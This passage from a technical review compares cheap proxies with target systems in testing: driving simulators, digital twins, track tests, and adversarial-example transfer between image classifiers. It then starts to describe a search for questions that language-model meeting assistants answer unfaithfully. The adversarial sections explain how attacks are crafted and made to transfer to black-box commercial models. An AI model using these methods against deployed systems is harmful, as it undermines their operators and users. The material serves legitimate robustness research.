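| Highway driving | 14.5 | 11% | 18–26% |
| Highway merging | 2.6 | 8% | 3–58% |
| Roundabout | 27.2 | 13% | 61–70% |

Each range in the last column covers the versions with two and three simulators. For merging, the 3% saving almost certainly belongs to the three-simulator version, although Shahrooei and colleagues list the two figures in the opposite order. That version ran half its tests in the detailed simulator and most of the rest in the medium one, so it could not have saved much.

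With two simulators, the average highway test took about 17% as much computation as a detailed test, but the computation per confirmed failure fell by only 26%. Each test must therefore have found, on average, less than a quarter as many real failures. On every task except the spacecraft landing, searching the detailed simulator alone found more real failures for the same number of tests.

Shahrooei and colleagues calculated each cost ratio by multiplying the ratio of running times by a measure of how similar the two simulators' results were, which makes an inaccurate simulator count as slower than it is. The actual time savings could therefore be somewhat larger. On the merging and roundabout tasks, the simulators differed mainly in how aggressively the other cars drove, so those results are weaker evidence of what happens when a simulator leaves out physical detail.

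### Predicting where two simulators agree

Testers need the detailed simulator only where its result would differ from the simple one's, so *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to predict whether the two simulators will give the same pass or fail result for a scenario. If the predicted chance of agreement is above 80%, SimFusion runs the scenario in the simple simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one. A genetic algorithm uses the results to propose new scenarios.

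They tested two driving systems that research teams also run on real vehicles. Autoware Mini had to brake for a pedestrian and respond to a car cutting in, and FrenetiX had to change lanes on a busy highway. The simple simulators gave Autoware Mini the exact positions of obstacles and used simpler models of vehicle motion. A simple test still took about 56% as long as a detailed one in the pedestrian scenario and 25% as long on the highway. If the steps in Koren and colleagues' tracker study had the same time ratios, the reused solver would reduce total computation at 25% but increase it at 56%.

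To train the classifier, Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both simulators. The simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but nearly all of these were passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both. For each driving system, at most about a quarter of the failures in one simulator also occurred in the other.

The published percentages imply a lift of about 1.4 for Autoware Mini and 0.4 for FrenetiX, but they are consistent with each other only if a footnote has swapped the two systems' names. A lift of 0.4 means that a FrenetiX scenario that failed in the simple simulator was less likely than average to fail in the detailed one, so a tester would have found failures there more often by choosing from the 592 scenarios at random.

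Searches in the simple simulator alone did correspondingly badly. Sorokin and colleagues gave every method the same search time and repeated each search six times. Another method used a learned predictor to skip tests in the detailed simulator when the result seemed clear.

| Average confirmed failures per search | Pedestrian | Cut-in | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
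| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Learned predictor | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone and ran 31% fewer detailed tests. Its failures also covered more kinds of behaviour in all three scenarios. Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier, but their comparison suggests that it contributed modestly. SimFusion's advantage over a version that chose the simulator for each test at random was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. Most of the gain over detailed testing therefore came from mixing the simulators.

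Speed does not fully explain why mixing simulators helped. In the cut-in scenario, SimFusion ran slightly fewer tests than the detailed-only search, but a larger share of them revealed failures (58% versus 40%).

Collecting the training data for the pedestrian scenario took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as a three-hour search. Including that time, spread over six searches, raises the time per failure from 44 seconds to 62. A team that ran only one search would need about 152 seconds per failure, slightly more than the 142 seconds of the detailed-only search. With two or more searches, SimFusion would be faster than the detailed-only search. These times exclude the detailed runs needed to confirm failures from the simple simulator.

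SimFusion still misses failures. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and re-ran them in the detailed one, 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the highway scenarios failed. SimFusion ran about 1,000 pedestrian scenarios in the simple simulator over the six searches, so it may have missed as many as 200 failures while finding 1,481.

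### Scenario libraries built with a stand-in driver

Testers can also keep the simulated road and replace the controller. A vehicle's real control software may be secret, or too slow to run in every scenario, so testers use a standard model of a driver as a stand-in. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, use such a model to build a library of dangerous scenarios on which to test many different vehicles. They give each scenario x a *criticality*,

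V(x) = P(S | x) × P(x),

where P(S | x) is the probability that the stand-in has an accident in the scenario and P(x) is how often the scenario occurs in recorded traffic. The library contains the scenarios with the highest criticality. This keeps out extreme situations that would challenge any vehicle but almost never happen.

The library is meant for estimating risk. Testers draw most scenarios from it in proportion to their criticality, draw a small share from outside it, and weight the results by importance sampling. The scenarios from outside the library meet the support condition explained earlier, so the estimate stays unbiased. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part II* (2019) applies the method to three cases and reports that it needs several orders of magnitude fewer tests than random testing.

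A poor stand-in makes the scenario library less efficient. In *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Feng, Feng and colleagues divide the library's mistakes into *overweight* scenarios, which are included but do not challenge the vehicle, and *underweight* scenarios, which do challenge it but are missing. These resemble spurious and missed failures, respectively.

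To correct them, the team estimates the difference between vehicle and stand-in,

f(x) = P(A | x) − P(S | x),

where P(A | x) is the vehicle's own probability of an accident. The procedure begins with 50 tests, about half of them from outside the library. A Gaussian process then predicts where the vehicle and stand-in disagree, and by how much. The team uses another 50 tests, one at a time, mostly where a correction should do most to make the final estimate more precise. They then add the estimated difference to the stand-in's accident probabilities and build a new library.

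They tried this on a simulated car that another vehicle cuts in front of. Each scenario had a different combination of the gap between the vehicles and their difference in speed, and the team used 414,770 recorded cut-ins to determine how often each combination occurs. They deliberately chose a stand-in that behaved differently from the car. They continued testing until the margin of error was 20% of the accident rate.

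| Method | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| Random testing | 190,000 |
| Library from the stand-in | 2,090 |
| Corrected library | 121, including the 100 used for the correction |

Even the mismatched stand-in reduced the number of tests 91-fold, and the correction reduced it another 17-fold. Over 100 repetitions, the corrected method needed an average of 121 tests, with a standard deviation of 18. The repetitions are much better support than a single run, but they measure how soon the calculated margin of error became small enough, not how often the estimate was right.

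Only 21 tests remained after the correction, and about two of them would come from outside the new library. If the corrected stand-in still missed a kind of accident, the margin of error would probably look too small, as in the earlier two-region example. In this experiment, the correction seems to have missed little, because all three methods reached the same accident rate after enough tests. It had only a few thousand possible scenarios to cover.

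Realistic traffic takes many more variables to describe. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) studies an overtaking scenario with two other vehicles, which takes twelve variables to describe at each moment. A hundred tests are too few to map the difference between the vehicle and its stand-in across so many possibilities, so the method corrects for only the few variables that matter most to safety.

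*Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) corrects the results after the tests instead of building a new library of test scenarios. Testers subtract a control variate h(x) from each weighted result, then add back its known average. Because h(x) rises and falls with the result, this removes some of the variation that a poor proxy causes, without new tests.

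## Checks against other simulators and physical vehicles

In the experiments so far, the target always ran in a simulator, so even confirmed failures were only simulated. Running the same scenario on a test track shows whether a physical vehicle fails too. Comparing two detailed simulators is easier, and if their results for a scenario differ, at least one of them is wrong. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, calls the two possible errors false alarms, which are spurious failures, and false confidence, which comes from missed failures.

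### The same search in two commercial simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, a system that warns a driver about pedestrians ahead, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They kept the scene as plain as possible, with a straight road, one pedestrian crossing from the right, and no buildings or shadows. They described each scenario with five numbers: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and direction, and two coordinates for the pedestrian's starting position.

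In each simulator, a genetic algorithm searched for scenarios that brought the pedestrian close to the car. Forty searches of 150 minutes produced 400 scenarios per simulator, and all 800 ended in a collision or a near miss. Borg and colleagues counted a scenario as a failure if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other.

| | Found in PreScan, repeated in Pro-SiVIC | Found in Pro-SiVIC, repeated in PreScan |
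|---|---|---|
| Failures that recurred | 78 of 229 (34%) | 212 of 236 (90%) |
| Passes that became failures | 38 of 171 (22%) | 0 of 164 |
| Same result in both simulators | 53% | 94% |

Both columns compare the same two simulators, so the large difference between the columns must come from the scenarios each search selected. The search in PreScan probably favoured scenarios that are dangerous only because of how PreScan models them. Any search that optimises inside a single simulator runs this risk.

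PreScan's results would have been little help to a tester looking for failures in Pro-SiVIC. In Pro-SiVIC, PeVi failed in 34% of the scenarios that counted as failures in PreScan, only about 1.2 times its 29% failure rate across all 400 scenarios. The improvement over randomly chosen scenarios would probably be larger, since all 400 were collisions or near misses in PreScan, but Borg and colleagues did not repeat any random scenarios in Pro-SiVIC.

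The two simulators also differed in which conditions were dangerous. In PreScan, most failures happened when the car was travelling faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and speed separated most failures from passes. The only pattern common to both was that PeVi failed in every scenario where the car was going at least 72 km/h. In the experiments with earlier versions of an agent, dangerous kinds of conditions carried over better than individual failures did, but here most of those kinds did not carry over either.

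### Trusting only the failures that two simulators share

In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tried to use such disagreements to filter out spurious failures. They tested three neural networks that steer a car to keep it in its lane. The target was a *digital twin* (a simulated copy of a particular physical car) of a one-sixteenth-scale car. The proxies were two general-purpose simulators, BeamNG and Udacity. The team trained each network on images from all three simulators so that it could drive in any of them.

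They generated 10,260 roads and grouped them by number of turns and sharpest curve. They scored each group by multiplying the share of its roads that the network failed in BeamNG by the share it failed in Udacity. A group therefore scores 0 if the network fails every road in one simulator and none in the other, and 0.25 if it fails half the roads in each.

They measured how well these scores picked out the groups with a failure in the twin, not how many individual failures recurred. The measure was much the same average precision measure as in the DreamTest comparison, and random ranking would score roughly 0.1 to 0.2. BeamNG averaged 0.58, Udacity 0.50 and the combination 0.60 over the three networks and two kinds of image.

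The combination was the best predictor in four of the six cases, but its average gain over BeamNG alone was small. Its main benefit is that testers do not need to know in advance which simulator is better. It also lowers the score of any failure that only one simulator reproduces, so testers get fewer spurious failures but miss more real ones.

The two kinds of image were plain simulated ones and versions that another network had translated to look like photographs of a physical track. The correlation between the combined score and the twin's failure rate averaged 0.66 with plain images and 0.44 with translated ones. The drop may be partly because the networks trained on translated images failed less often, which left fewer failures to predict.

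### A small car and its digital twin

Biagiola and colleagues used the twin in place of the physical car, partly because *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) had found the steering angles in the two to be statistically indistinguishable. The same paper also found that the car and its twin followed significantly different paths around the same track.

Stocco and colleagues built a digital copy of an 11-metre indoor track and matched the simulated camera to the real one. They trained each of three steering networks twice, once on simulated images and once on real ones, and all six drove 50 laps without leaving the track. To make them fail, the team altered the camera images during the drive, using either *corruptions* such as blur, fog or changed brightness, or *adversarial* patterns calculated to push the steering to one side. They ran each of the 321 combinations of network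 and alteration for one lap in the simulator and one on the physical track.

| | Corrupted images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations tested | 285 | 36 |
| Failures in the simulator | 197 | 32 |
| Failures on the physical car | 206 | 22 |
| Simulated failures that recurred | about 180 (91%) | 22 (69%) |
| Simulated passes that failed on the car | 25 of 86 (29%) | 0 of 4 |

The number of recurring failures under corruption is approximate because it combines two sets of totals that differ slightly (one has 86 simulated passes and the other 88). Stocco and colleagues report that 58% of the results under corruption matched, but they required failures to be equally severe to count as a match. About 85% matched on pass or fail alone.

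The simulator predicted the car's failures under corruption well. The car failed in 91% of the tests that failed in simulation and in 29% of those that passed. The lift was only about 1.3, but even a perfect proxy would have reached only about 1.4, because the car failed in 72% of all these tests. The strongest corruptions would probably make most networks fail in any setting, so the experiment is weak evidence about rare failures, which depend on finer details.

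When the images contained adversarial patterns, the simulator produced some failures that did not occur on the physical track, but it missed none that did. One network, Chauffeur, failed 8 of 12 laps in the simulator and none on the track. Stocco and colleagues think that noise in real images makes the patterns less effective. They conclude that simulation is enough for this kind of test. However, a developer who relied on it would spend time fixing failures that the car does not have.

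The physical car and its twin ran separately trained versions of each network, so some of the disagreement in both comparisons may come from the networks rather than the simulator.

### Simulated cases on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a full-size Lincoln running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then walks on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping and how long the pause lasted. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

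The team ran 1,294 cases in a simulated copy of a California test track, and about 26 (2%) were unsafe. They then ran seven cases on the physical track, where a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, with settings close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with settings far from unsafe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

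One of the unsafe runs ended in a collision with the dummy. The transfer rate was 63% by run and 100% by case, because both simulated failures recurred at least twice. If all 23 runs were independent, a gap this large between simulated failures and passes would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the eight runs of simulated failures came from only two cases, so they are weak evidence of how the other 24 cases would have turned out.

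### Why missed failures are hard to count on a track

Suppose a team has time for 26 track runs. Fremont and colleagues did about that many in half a day, after eight people had spent another half day setting up. If the team ran each of 26 simulated failures once and 16 recurred, it would know the transfer rate to within about 19 percentage points.

The team would learn much less about missed failures from the same 26 runs. If it chose 26 simulated passes at random and every run was safe, the rule of three would only put the unsafe rate below about 11.5%, so up to 146 of the 1,268 simulated passes could still be unsafe, nine times the number of confirmed failures. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 safe runs, or 12 half-days of driving, and up to about 13 failures could still be missed.

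Fremont and colleagues report that when cases that had passed in simulation were run with a physical vehicle, 14 of the 15 runs (93.3%) were safe. If these runs were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate would be 0.2% to 32%, and the simulator could have missed anywhere from two to about 400 failures. But the team picked the five cases by hand, some because they were close to failures and some because they were far from them.

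Testers can more quickly find failures that the simulation missed if its results help show which passes are doubtful. The simulated distance from the pedestrian was not a reliable sign of what would happen on the track. In the case that passed in simulation but failed on the track, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres away, farther than in one of the two cases chosen as clearly safe. The real car came within 1.94 metres.

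Stocco and colleagues had more success with the network's uncertainty. They ran the network repeatedly on each simulated image with parts of it randomly switched off, and measured how much the steering angle varied. Of the 86 runs that passed in simulation, they selected 42 for high uncertainty. On the physical car, 21 of those failed, compared with 4 of the other 44. Testing only the uncertain runs would find a failure every two runs instead of every 3.4, but would miss those four failures. Stocco and colleagues describe this loss as 5%, which is four of all 86 runs, but it is 16% of the 25 failures that didn't occur in simulation.

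### Sources of disagreement

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) separated the effects of sensing and motion by replacing the simulation with reality one part at a time, as a small car drove around obstacles on indoor tracks.

| Type of test | Motion of the car | Input from the sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Simulated |
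| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with simulated objects added |
| Real-world test | Real | Real |

In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, infrared cameras tracked the physical car, and the simulator drew what a car in that position would see. A change in behaviour between simulation and vehicle-in-the-loop testing points to the modelling of motion, while a change between vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality testing points to the sensors. Over hundreds of tests with two driving systems, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that sensing mattered more than motion and that mixed reality reproduced the real failures best. Mixed reality avoids crashes into real obstacles, but every run needs the physical car, so it is much slower than a fully simulated proxy.

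Motion mattered more than detection in Borg and colleagues' comparison. Of the 151 PreScan failures that did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, and 45 because PeVi detected the pedestrian. A small difference in timing can remove a near miss, which here meant coming within one metre or half a second of a collision. At 72 km/h, a car travels two metres in a tenth of a second. PeVi only gives warnings, so its detection errors cannot change the car's path, whereas each error by a network that steers changes the camera images it receives next.

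The physical tests point to several more specific causes:

- **Light and sensor noise.** When Stocco and colleagues changed the brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the networks completed 18 of 45 laps in the simulator and only 7 on the physical track. Fremont and colleagues note that their simulated laser scanner returned fewer points than the real one.
- **Mechanics.** Friction, battery voltage and the delay before the wheels respond all affected the small car. The simulated Lincoln turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly.
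- **Starting conditions.** GPS errors could change where the Lincoln began, and a person had to trigger the pedestrian dummy by hand.
- **Computing hardware.** Apollo ran on different computers in the simulator and in the car, which could change the timing of its decisions.

*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, adds a cause of mismatch between simulator and vehicle that better simulation cannot remove. One participant said that a network may behave differently after engineers convert and compress it for the vehicle's more limited computer. In that case, a simulator that runs the original network tests a slightly different agent from the one in the vehicle.

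### Simulator runs that do not repeat

Software testers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between identical runs in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. A later study, summarised in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), judged a third of CARLA driving scenarios to be potentially flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that only 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure.

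The variation between runs can come from physics calculations, image rendering, or several processes running at once, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026). It can also come from between the simulator and the driving software. In Borg and colleagues' Pro-SiVIC setup, a fifth of the messages never reached PeVi, so they ran each scenario 20 times and used the most common measurements. Fremont and colleagues re-ran four of their track tests five times each in a deterministic simulator, and the car still took a different path each time. They attribute this to Apollo or its connection with the simulator.

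Flaky tests can lower the transfer rate between two simulators. Chance may have had the same effect when Xu and colleagues re-ran the humanoid's log. Repeating the failures in the original simulator shows how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

A search makes this worse if it runs each candidate only once. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) warns that such a search may build new candidates from flaky ones and waste much of its effort. Fremont and colleagues suggest track-testing the cases that vary little between simulations, since these are more likely to recur on the track. But a physical car can also fail intermittently, so discarding flaky tests, as some researchers do, can discard real failures. The two simulated failures that Fremont and colleagues took to the track were unsafe there in two and three of four runs, so a rule that kept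 only consistent failures would have rejected both.

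## Experiments on image classifiers that show what governs transfer

A test on a physical vehicle differs from its simulation in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a failure did or didn't carry over. Experiments on image classifiers are easier to control because researchers can train two models on the same pictures or on different ones, change one thing about the training, and try every input on both. Most of this work dates from 2013 to 2019 and used networks now far out of date, so its transfer rates are mainly of historical interest, but it is still the most controlled evidence on why an input that makes one trained model fail often makes another fail too.

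The failures in these experiments are *adversarial examples*. To make one, a researcher takes an image that a model classifies correctly and slightly changes its pixels in the way that most increases the model's *loss*, a measure of how wrong its answer is. The gradient of the loss shows how changing each pixel would affect it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a fast method that calculates the gradient once and changes every pixel by a small amount in the direction that increases the loss. The model can then give a wrong answer with high confidence, even if a person sees almost no difference. The model used to calculate the gradient is the proxy, and the target is any other model that receives the changed image.

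### How researchers found and measured transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that these images could also fool networks that had a different design or were trained on a separate set of images. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested other kinds of model, such as decision trees, and attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. To attack each commercial classifier, they trained a proxy on the target's answers to their queries.

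*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) states that reported transfer rates ranged from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. The rate also depends on which images are counted. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted an image only if both models classified the original correctly and the changed version fooled the proxy. Otherwise, the target's ordinary mistakes would count as transfer.

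Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ran the first extensive study of transfer on large networks. They took 100 photographs that five networks, each choosing among 1,000 labels, all classified correctly. For each photograph, they searched for a change that would cause any error, and separately for one that would produce a wrong label chosen in advance. They also searched using four of the networks at once, by optimising the average of their outputs, and tested the result on the fifth.

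| Change to the image | Average size of change, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Images with the intended error on another network |
|---|---|---|
| Any error, one proxy | 23 | 61–95% |
| Any error, one proxy, tiny change | 1.3 | 0–16% |
| Any error, four proxies | 17 | 94–100% |
| Chosen error, one proxy | 23 | 0–4% |
| Chosen error, one proxy, larger change | 31 | 0–5% |
| Chosen error, four proxies | 30 | 11–46% |
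| Random noise, any error | 24 | 14–33% |

With one proxy and changes of normal size, the average transfer rate for any error was 80%. Random noise of about the same size caused errors on 23% of the images, so the lift was about 3.5. With tiny changes, the transfer rate fell to 8%, but random noise almost four times as large as those changes caused errors on fewer than 2% of the images, so the lift was about 5 or more. The proxy was at least as good a guide with tiny changes as with normal ones, despite the lower transfer rate.

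Causing a chosen error was far harder. A change that made the proxy label a dog as a sea lion usually made the target label it as something else. The errors were still related. When changes calculated on one network caused any error on two networks, the two gave the same wrong label 13% to 40% of the time, even though 999 wrong labels were possible.

Testers therefore need to decide what counts as a failure before they calculate a transfer rate. A proxy may look excellent when any wrong answer counts but be almost useless for finding one particular harmful behaviour.

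Searching several proxies at once helped with both tasks. For a chosen error, it raised the average success rate from under 2% to 32%. The larger changes do not explain this increase, because they made little difference with one proxy. Three of the five networks were versions of the ResNet design. When the target was a ResNet and the proxies included the other two, the success rate was 38% to 46%. It was only 11% and 24% for the other two networks, for which no proxy had a similar design.

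Liu and colleagues also tried 200 of the chosen-error images on Clarifai, a commercial service whose training data and labels they did not know. Of the images made with one proxy, 57% received labels unrelated to the original picture and 2% received labels close to the chosen one. With four proxies, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged these matches by eye.

### Sensitivity, alignment and smoothness

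Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived three influences on transfer. Suppose a tester may change an image by a distance of at most ε. The most harmful small change for the proxy follows the proxy's gradient. Its effect on the target is approximately

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × S × R.

Here S is the length of the target's gradient, ‖∇ℓ_target‖, which measures how *sensitive* the target is to small changes. R is the *gradient alignment*,

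R = (∇ℓ_proxy · ∇ℓ_target) / (‖∇ℓ_proxy‖ × ‖∇ℓ_target‖),

the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A direct attack on the target would raise its loss by ε × S, so R is the fraction of that damage that the proxy's change achieves. With R = 0.5, the change does half as much harm as a direct attack of the same size.

This formula uses alignment to measure how much two models share their weaknesses, whereas the product rule used earlier for weaker agents assumes that they do.

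The third influence is how much the proxy's loss at a given point varies when researchers retrain the proxy on a different sample of data. A very flexible model's loss can have sharp peaks that depend on which examples happened to be in its training set. A search may climb one of these peaks and return a failure that no other model shares, not even a retrained copy of the proxy.

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten eights and nines and on Android malware. They trained two versions of each type of model, a more complex one and a less complex one with stronger *regularisation*, a penalty or limit that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. For the digits, they trained the proxy and the target on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated the experiment ten times with different sets.

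More complex targets were easier to fool, and less complex proxies produced changes that transferred better. Alignment also predicted how close a transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a direct one. Proxies trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it. "Less complex" here means smoother, so these results do not show that a smaller or less accurate model is generally a better proxy.

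A small change to an input can flip a decision tree's answer, even though the tree has no gradient to follow. One tree classified a digit by checking whether one pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change calculated on another model raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, and the tree changed its answer. Forests of such trees were much harder to fool on malware, where the attack altered only a few features of each program.

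The alignment formula fits larger networks less well. Liu and colleagues found average alignments of only 0.01 to 0.04 between their five networks, yet most changes that caused any error transferred. The formula is accurate only for small changes or nearly linear models, and these changes were about 18 times as large as ones that already fooled the proxy. The gradient's direction can change a lot over that distance, so alignment at the original image predicts transfer poorly. The low transfer rate for tiny changes fits the formula better.

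### Errors in shared directions

A more direct explanation comes from the *decision boundary*, the surface in the space of possible inputs where a model's answer changes. Tramèr and colleagues measured how much an image of a digit had to change to cross it. In the adversarial direction, one network's boundary was 1.64 units away on average, and a second network's was 0.32 units from the first. A change of 5 units goes well past both. Training the second network on adversarial examples, a defence called *adversarial training*, widened the gap to 0.63 units, still too little to prevent transfer.

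This suggests that testers should favour conditions on which the proxy fails by a wide margin. Demontis and colleagues also point out that changes transfer better when they make the proxy confidently wrong than when they are just large enough to fool it. Adaptive stress testing searches instead for the most probable crash, which may need only a slight disturbance, so its crashes could be less likely to recur on another system.

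An image can also be changed in many directions that lead to an error. Tramèr and colleagues looked for harmful changes at right angles to one another. For two simple networks, they found an average of 44 such directions per image on the proxy, and 25 of them also fooled the target. Random combinations of the directions fooled the proxy 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, which are better suited to images, they found only 15 directions on the proxy, and about two of them also fooled the target.

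Their most useful result for ordinary testing comes from measuring in the direction from one real image to the nearest real image of a different class. The models' boundaries were close together in this direction too, usually closer to each other than to the original image. Models with similar boundaries between digits should also make some of the same natural mistakes. But the measurements covered only digits and malware, and gave average distances rather than the number of natural errors the models shared.

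### A case where transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues also showed that two models can both be easy to fool yet share no adversarial examples. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell threes from sevens. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them.

The team then added a signal to two pixels in the centre of each image. In a three, one pixel was positive and the other negative, while in a seven the two had the same sign. A linear model cannot use this signal because neither pixel is informative on its own. The quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product always identifies the digit.

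After retraining, changes to the two central pixels fooled only the quadratic model, while the usual changes across the whole image fooled only the linear model. A tester using the linear model as a proxy would have missed the quadratic model's new weakness, however long the search ran.

This is a serious concern when the target is more capable than the proxy, because the target may rely on patterns that the proxy cannot detect. The example is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way.

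### Shared predictive features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes transfer to what models learn from their data. A *feature* is any quantity f(x) that a model can calculate from an image x. If the two classes are labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y × f(x) is positive. A useful feature is *non-robust* if a small, deliberately chosen change to the image can destroy or reverse that agreement. Models trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses one of these features can make them all misclassify the image.

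To test this, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly so that a standard model assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A picture of a dog, for example, would still look like a dog to a person but carry the label "cat". They trained a new model on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

When the new labels were random, the new model was right 63% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, all images in a given class received the same wrong label, so a model that relied on what people see would have learned the wrong answers. The new model was still right 44% of the time. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that are useful for classifying ordinary images.

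The link to transfer is less firmly established. The team used a ResNet-50 to change images in this way, then trained five network designs on them. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Shared features would produce this pattern, but five designs are a small sample. Ilyas and colleagues also cite adversarial examples that another researcher built to exploit no such features. Those did not transfer, which supports the explanation but also shows that some failures are specific to one model.

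### Which early claims have held up

Later studies have used more models and images. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), for example, collected 190 image classifiers and used 5,000 test images, 50 times as many as Liu and colleagues used. It also excluded the proxies from the set of targets, because a direct attack on a proxy would otherwise count as a transfer.

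In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers have lacked a standard way to evaluate attacks, which may have biased earlier assessments. Their criticism applies mainly to claims that one attack method is better than another, and they still treat transfer itself as a practical security problem.

Work on adversarial training, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input, supports the finding that smoother proxies work better. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that models trained this way produced examples that transferred better than those from standard models, though the benefit shrank when the training was too strong. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, reached a similar conclusion with 36 models, including vision transformers, a newer design. Failures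 found on a proxy that is harder to fool can therefore be more likely to transfer to the target, as with the sturdy proxy in the invented example at the start, but such a proxy may also miss more of the target's failures.

Two early explanations have weaker support. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, which would lead different models to learn similar weights. This is hard to reconcile with the almost perpendicular gradients that Liu and colleagues measured. The second explanation, that transferable changes occupy a small set of shared directions, remains uncertain. *PubDef* (2023) looked for such a set using 264 adversarial versions of each image. It found some evidence, but only among proxies trained to be robust, and it reports results for only three images.

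### Natural failures

Adversarial examples are computed, and almost none would occur in normal use. Random noise of the same size as the computed changes caused far fewer errors. An 80% transfer rate for adversarial examples therefore does not predict how often failures on ordinary inputs transfer.

The target in these experiments was also usually no more reliable than the proxy. Liu and colleagues' five networks misclassified 25% to 32% of ordinary test photographs, so they are poor stand-ins for a system that fails once in 100,000 runs. The alignment formula implies that the same change would do less harm to a much less sensitive target, even if the two models' weak directions matched exactly. Comparisons between language models of different strength are closer to this situation, because the test questions can be ones a user might ask.

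The explanations are more likely than the numbers to apply to natural failures. Models trained on similar data tend to rely on the same patterns, so they should fail on the same inputs when those patterns are unreliable. Searching the proxy will probably miss more of the target's failures if the two models' training data differ or the target can use patterns that the proxy cannot.

Using several proxies should also help with natural failures, as long as the proxies differ enough. But, as with paired simulators, keeping only the failures that most of them share can discard real ones. In the two-pixel example, if nine proxies were linear and one was quadratic, only the quadratic proxy could reveal the quadratic target's weakness.

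## Measurements across language models of different strength

The image classifiers in the last section failed about equally often, and mostly on inputs that nobody would meet in normal use. Tests of language models can be closer to what a tester needs, because they can use a weak model as the proxy, a stronger one as the target, and questions that a user might ask. Khairy and colleagues at Microsoft made the most direct measurement of this kind. They searched for questions that meeting assistants answer unfaithfully, for example by crediting a proposal to the wrong person or reporting a decision that nobody made.

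### Searching for questions that assistants get wrong

The team used 20 transcripts of product design meetings, research meetings and parliamentary sessions. They ran the same search separately on three assistants, from weakest to strongest: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2-chat. Each round of the search has five steps.

1. A planner picks ten kinds of reasoning to test, such as recalling who said something or putting events in order. It sees the results of earlier questions but not the transcript.
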